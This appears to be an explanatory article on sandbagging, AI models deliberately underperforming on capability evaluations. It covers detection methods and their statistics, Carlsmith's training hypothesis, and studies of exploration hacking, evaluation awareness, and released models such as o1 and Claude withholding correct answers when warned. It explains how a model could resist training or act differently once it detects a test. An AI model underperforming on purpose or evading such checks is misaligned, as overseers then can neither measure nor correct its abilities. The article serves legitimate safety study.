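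Without special instructions, the models did about equally well on both versions. The researcher then told them to answer wrongly if a question looked like a lab's test of their abilities, and correctly if it looked natural. Accuracy was more than 50% lower on the formal versions. GPT-5.2 answered the casual versions as accurately as it had without the instruction, so it apparently didn't take them for a test. When the researcher added a sentence saying the casual questions were part of an evaluation, accuracy fell on those too.

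This shows that the models could tell the two wordings apart. It doesn't show that the method would catch a model that underperforms for its own reasons, because these models had been told to respond to exactly the difference that the test measured. The comparison would also show no difference if a model treated both versions as tests. That happened in early trials with multiple-choice questions, which looked like an evaluation even when worded casually, so the pilot used open questions.

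### What each explanation predicts

No single one of these methods is reliable, but the explanations for a wrong answer still make different predictions.

| Observation | If the answer is hard to find | If retrieval fails | If the model withholds effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Successes build up as the pass rate implies | Successes may build up, or the same mistake may recur | Successes may never appear |
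| Which questions fail | Harder ones | Facts the model saw rarely, or questions that reverse a familiar fact | Those that seem to test a sensitive ability, including easy ones |
| Same question, different apparent purpose | Little change | Little change | Large change |
| Training on one correct example | Usually a small gain | Usually a small gain | Often a large gain |
| Judging a supplied answer | Good if the answer is easy to check | Often good | Good, or poor if the model withholds there too |

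Counting successes over many attempts can't rule out withholding. Suppose a model could solve a problem on 80% of attempts but holds back on a random 95% of attempts. Its pass rate is 4%, and its successes accumulate just as they would for an honest model with the same pass rate. Having no successes at all is more consistent with systematic avoidance, but an honest model can also fail every time.

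Comparing performance on equally hard problems is more informative. If a model solves 90% of chemistry problems and 30% of equally hard virology problems, difficulty can't explain the difference. The model might be withholding answers, but it might also have seen little virology in training, or its developer might have tried to remove dangerous knowledge. Taylor and colleagues point out that superficial removal could cause a model to underperform by accident. Failures can therefore be concentrated in one topic even if the model isn't responding to the purpose of the test.

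It is better to keep the question the same and change only its apparent purpose. *Propensities Please* does this with data-analysis questions. In one condition the model sees only the question, and in the other a note warns that doing well will lead to the removal of dangerous abilities. A correct answer in the first condition establishes the ability that a wrong answer in the second conceals. (Its prompt also told the model to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests, so this is again a test of a model that was told what to do.)

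The note itself could distract an honest model, so the comparison also needs a similar note with a different incentive. In their Mistral experiment, Tice and colleagues used a control note under which the model would not be deployed if it did badly. If accuracy falls only when the note gives the model a reason to do badly, distraction is probably not the cause.

Verification gives a much less clear prediction, because a model that withholds answers may also pretend not to recognize them. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a set of questions but answers only 30% correctly and judges candidates with 65% balanced accuracy. The know-or-guess calculation converts 65% to 30%, so there is no gap, even though the model is withholding correct answers to half the questions. A model that withholds when writing answers but not when judging them could show a large gap. The size of the gap therefore doesn't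 indicate how much a model is withholding.

### How much should a gap change one's mind?

Suppose that before any testing, the chance that a model is withholding effort on a task is 2%. Suppose also that a gap appears in 50% of cases of withholding and 60% of honest cases. The gap is less common in cases of withholding because some models would also hide their ability to verify. By Bayes' rule, the probability of withholding after finding a gap is

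(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.60) ≈ 1.7%.

So the gap makes withholding slightly less likely. All these numbers are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the 2% starting probability. A gap is evidence of withholding only if withholding models show one more often than honest models do.

Now suppose that a more specific sign appears in 30% of cases of withholding but only 0.1% of honest ones. This sign might be a large drop in accuracy that occurs only when a note attaches a penalty to doing well, and that recurs on new questions. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 cases, 200 of which involve withholding.

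| Finding | Withholding cases | Honest cases | Share that are withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 100 | 5,880 | 1.7% |
| Specific sign | 60 | about 10 | 86% |
| No specific sign | 140 | about 9,790 | 1.4% |

Honest models almost never show this sign, so finding it is strong evidence of deliberate underperformance. But most models that underperform deliberately don't show it either, so its absence is only slightly reassuring.

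The 86% depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. The probability would fall to 38% if the sign appeared in 1% of honest cases, and to about 6% if it appeared in 10%. A handful of models is too few to establish a rate of 0.1%. Even if a sign never appeared in 3,000 independent honest cases, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. The investigators in the auditing game suspected all three honest models in the first round, so their false-alarm rate was far higher than that.

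More signs of deliberate underperformance help only if they don't all have the same cause. Odd phrasing could make a model's answers look suspicious and also set off a probe, so counting these as two independent signs would overstate the evidence.

### Withholding on tasks that people can check

Even if people can't tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose, they may be able to train it to stop. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model that isn't vastly superhuman to do a task it is capable of, as long as people can check whether it has done it. They don't need to know how to do the task themselves. In his example, a blue banana appears on a computer's screen only if someone has hacked the computer. People who can't hack it can still see the banana and reward the model for making it appear.

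If the hypothesis is true, people could use their own generator–verifier gap to bring out a model's abilities. They would only need to recognize success at a task, not be able to do it themselves, and this could work even if the model would prefer to hide the ability. Carlsmith isn't sure the hypothesis is true. One reason to believe it is that the model already has the knowledge, and training can reinforce any change that makes the model more likely to use it.

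The main objection is that training by reward works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In a common method, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training favours those that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail equally, none is favoured. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 20% of the time will produce at least one success in 83% of groups. A model that holds back so that it succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts will produce one in just 0.8% of groups. Training would show the same lack of progress if the problem were too hard for the model.

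Supervised training avoids this problem because people supply the correct answer, but it works only when they know it. Carlsmith therefore also considers a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can do themselves. He adds that a model may not know which tasks those are. If it fails at a task people can demonstrate, they can train it on demonstrations and perhaps change it in other ways it would want to avoid. This could make sandbagging risky even on tasks where it would have worked.

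Critics have suggested exceptions. For example, a model might have a secret phrase that makes other copies of itself misbehave. People could check whether a given phrase has that effect, but the model could avoid ever writing the phrase, confident that they don't know it. Critics also argue that the hypothesis may be true by definition. If a model counts as "capable" of a task only when a little training gets it to do the task, then training can bring out every capability. One proposed remedy is to ask instead whether the model would do the task if that served its own goals. This is closer to what people worry about, but much harder to measure.

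Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether models can resist training by reward. They trained Qwen3-14B to do badly on programming problems that appeared to come from a safety evaluation. It then passed about 65% of test cases on other problems and 20% on the apparent evaluation. Next, the researchers rewarded versions of the model for correct programs. Versions that had received less of the original training doubled or tripled their scores, but the most thoroughly trained version hardly improved, though it still did well on ordinary problems. In a similar experiment with biology questions, accuracy on the apparent evaluation fell although the researchers were rewarding correct answers.

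Supervised training then restored the programming ability in about 100 steps. The correct programs came from a much smaller model, so they probably didn't teach the larger one much programming it didn't already know. These results count against the broad hypothesis for models trained to resist, and support the weaker one. They don't show that a model would learn to resist on its own.

People can often check work only imperfectly. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) studied a sandbagging model supervised by weaker models. Training it by reward alone usually taught it to fool its supervisor instead of solving the problems. Training it first on the supervisor's answers and then by reward restored most of its ability. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* (2026), this combination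 recovered 88–99% of full performance, even when the supervisor was as weak as Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised training alone recovered 83–99% with just ten verified examples.

This worked only while the model couldn't tell training from later use. When the researchers gave it clues that it could use to tell them apart, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The model could do well during training and go back to underperforming afterwards, so even if training can make a model show an ability, it may not make the model keep using it.

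### Models that nobody trained to underperform

There is less evidence about models as companies release them, and most of it comes from situations researchers designed to tempt them to underperform. Tice and colleagues based their Mistral test on an earlier one in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed without being told to. These cases show that some ordinary models will withhold correct answers when they read that doing well will have bad consequences. They don't show how often models do this when they haven't read such a warning.

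Jang and colleagues also found that some current frontier models reasoned explicitly about deliberately underperforming during training once they had enough information about how the training worked. The models did so more often when they found this information in their environment than when the prompt stated it. The researchers concluded that the models were more limited in their tendency to act on such plans than in their ability to reason about them.

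*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference between intention and action. Given prompts designed to make them strongly aware of being tested, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform, then produced correct code anyway. A stated intention to fail is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that a particular wrong answer was deliberate.

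Asking a model directly is even less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes/no questions about whether they sandbag. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly confessed on three, including one about whether its developers had trained it to underperform on certain evaluations. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly confessed on six.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows that models increasingly recognize test scenarios and adjust their behaviour. A model has to recognize a test before it can underperform only on tests, but it could also respond by being more careful or trying harder. To find out whether it is hiding an ability, researchers would still have to check whether it does worse on the same tasks when it thinks it is being tested.
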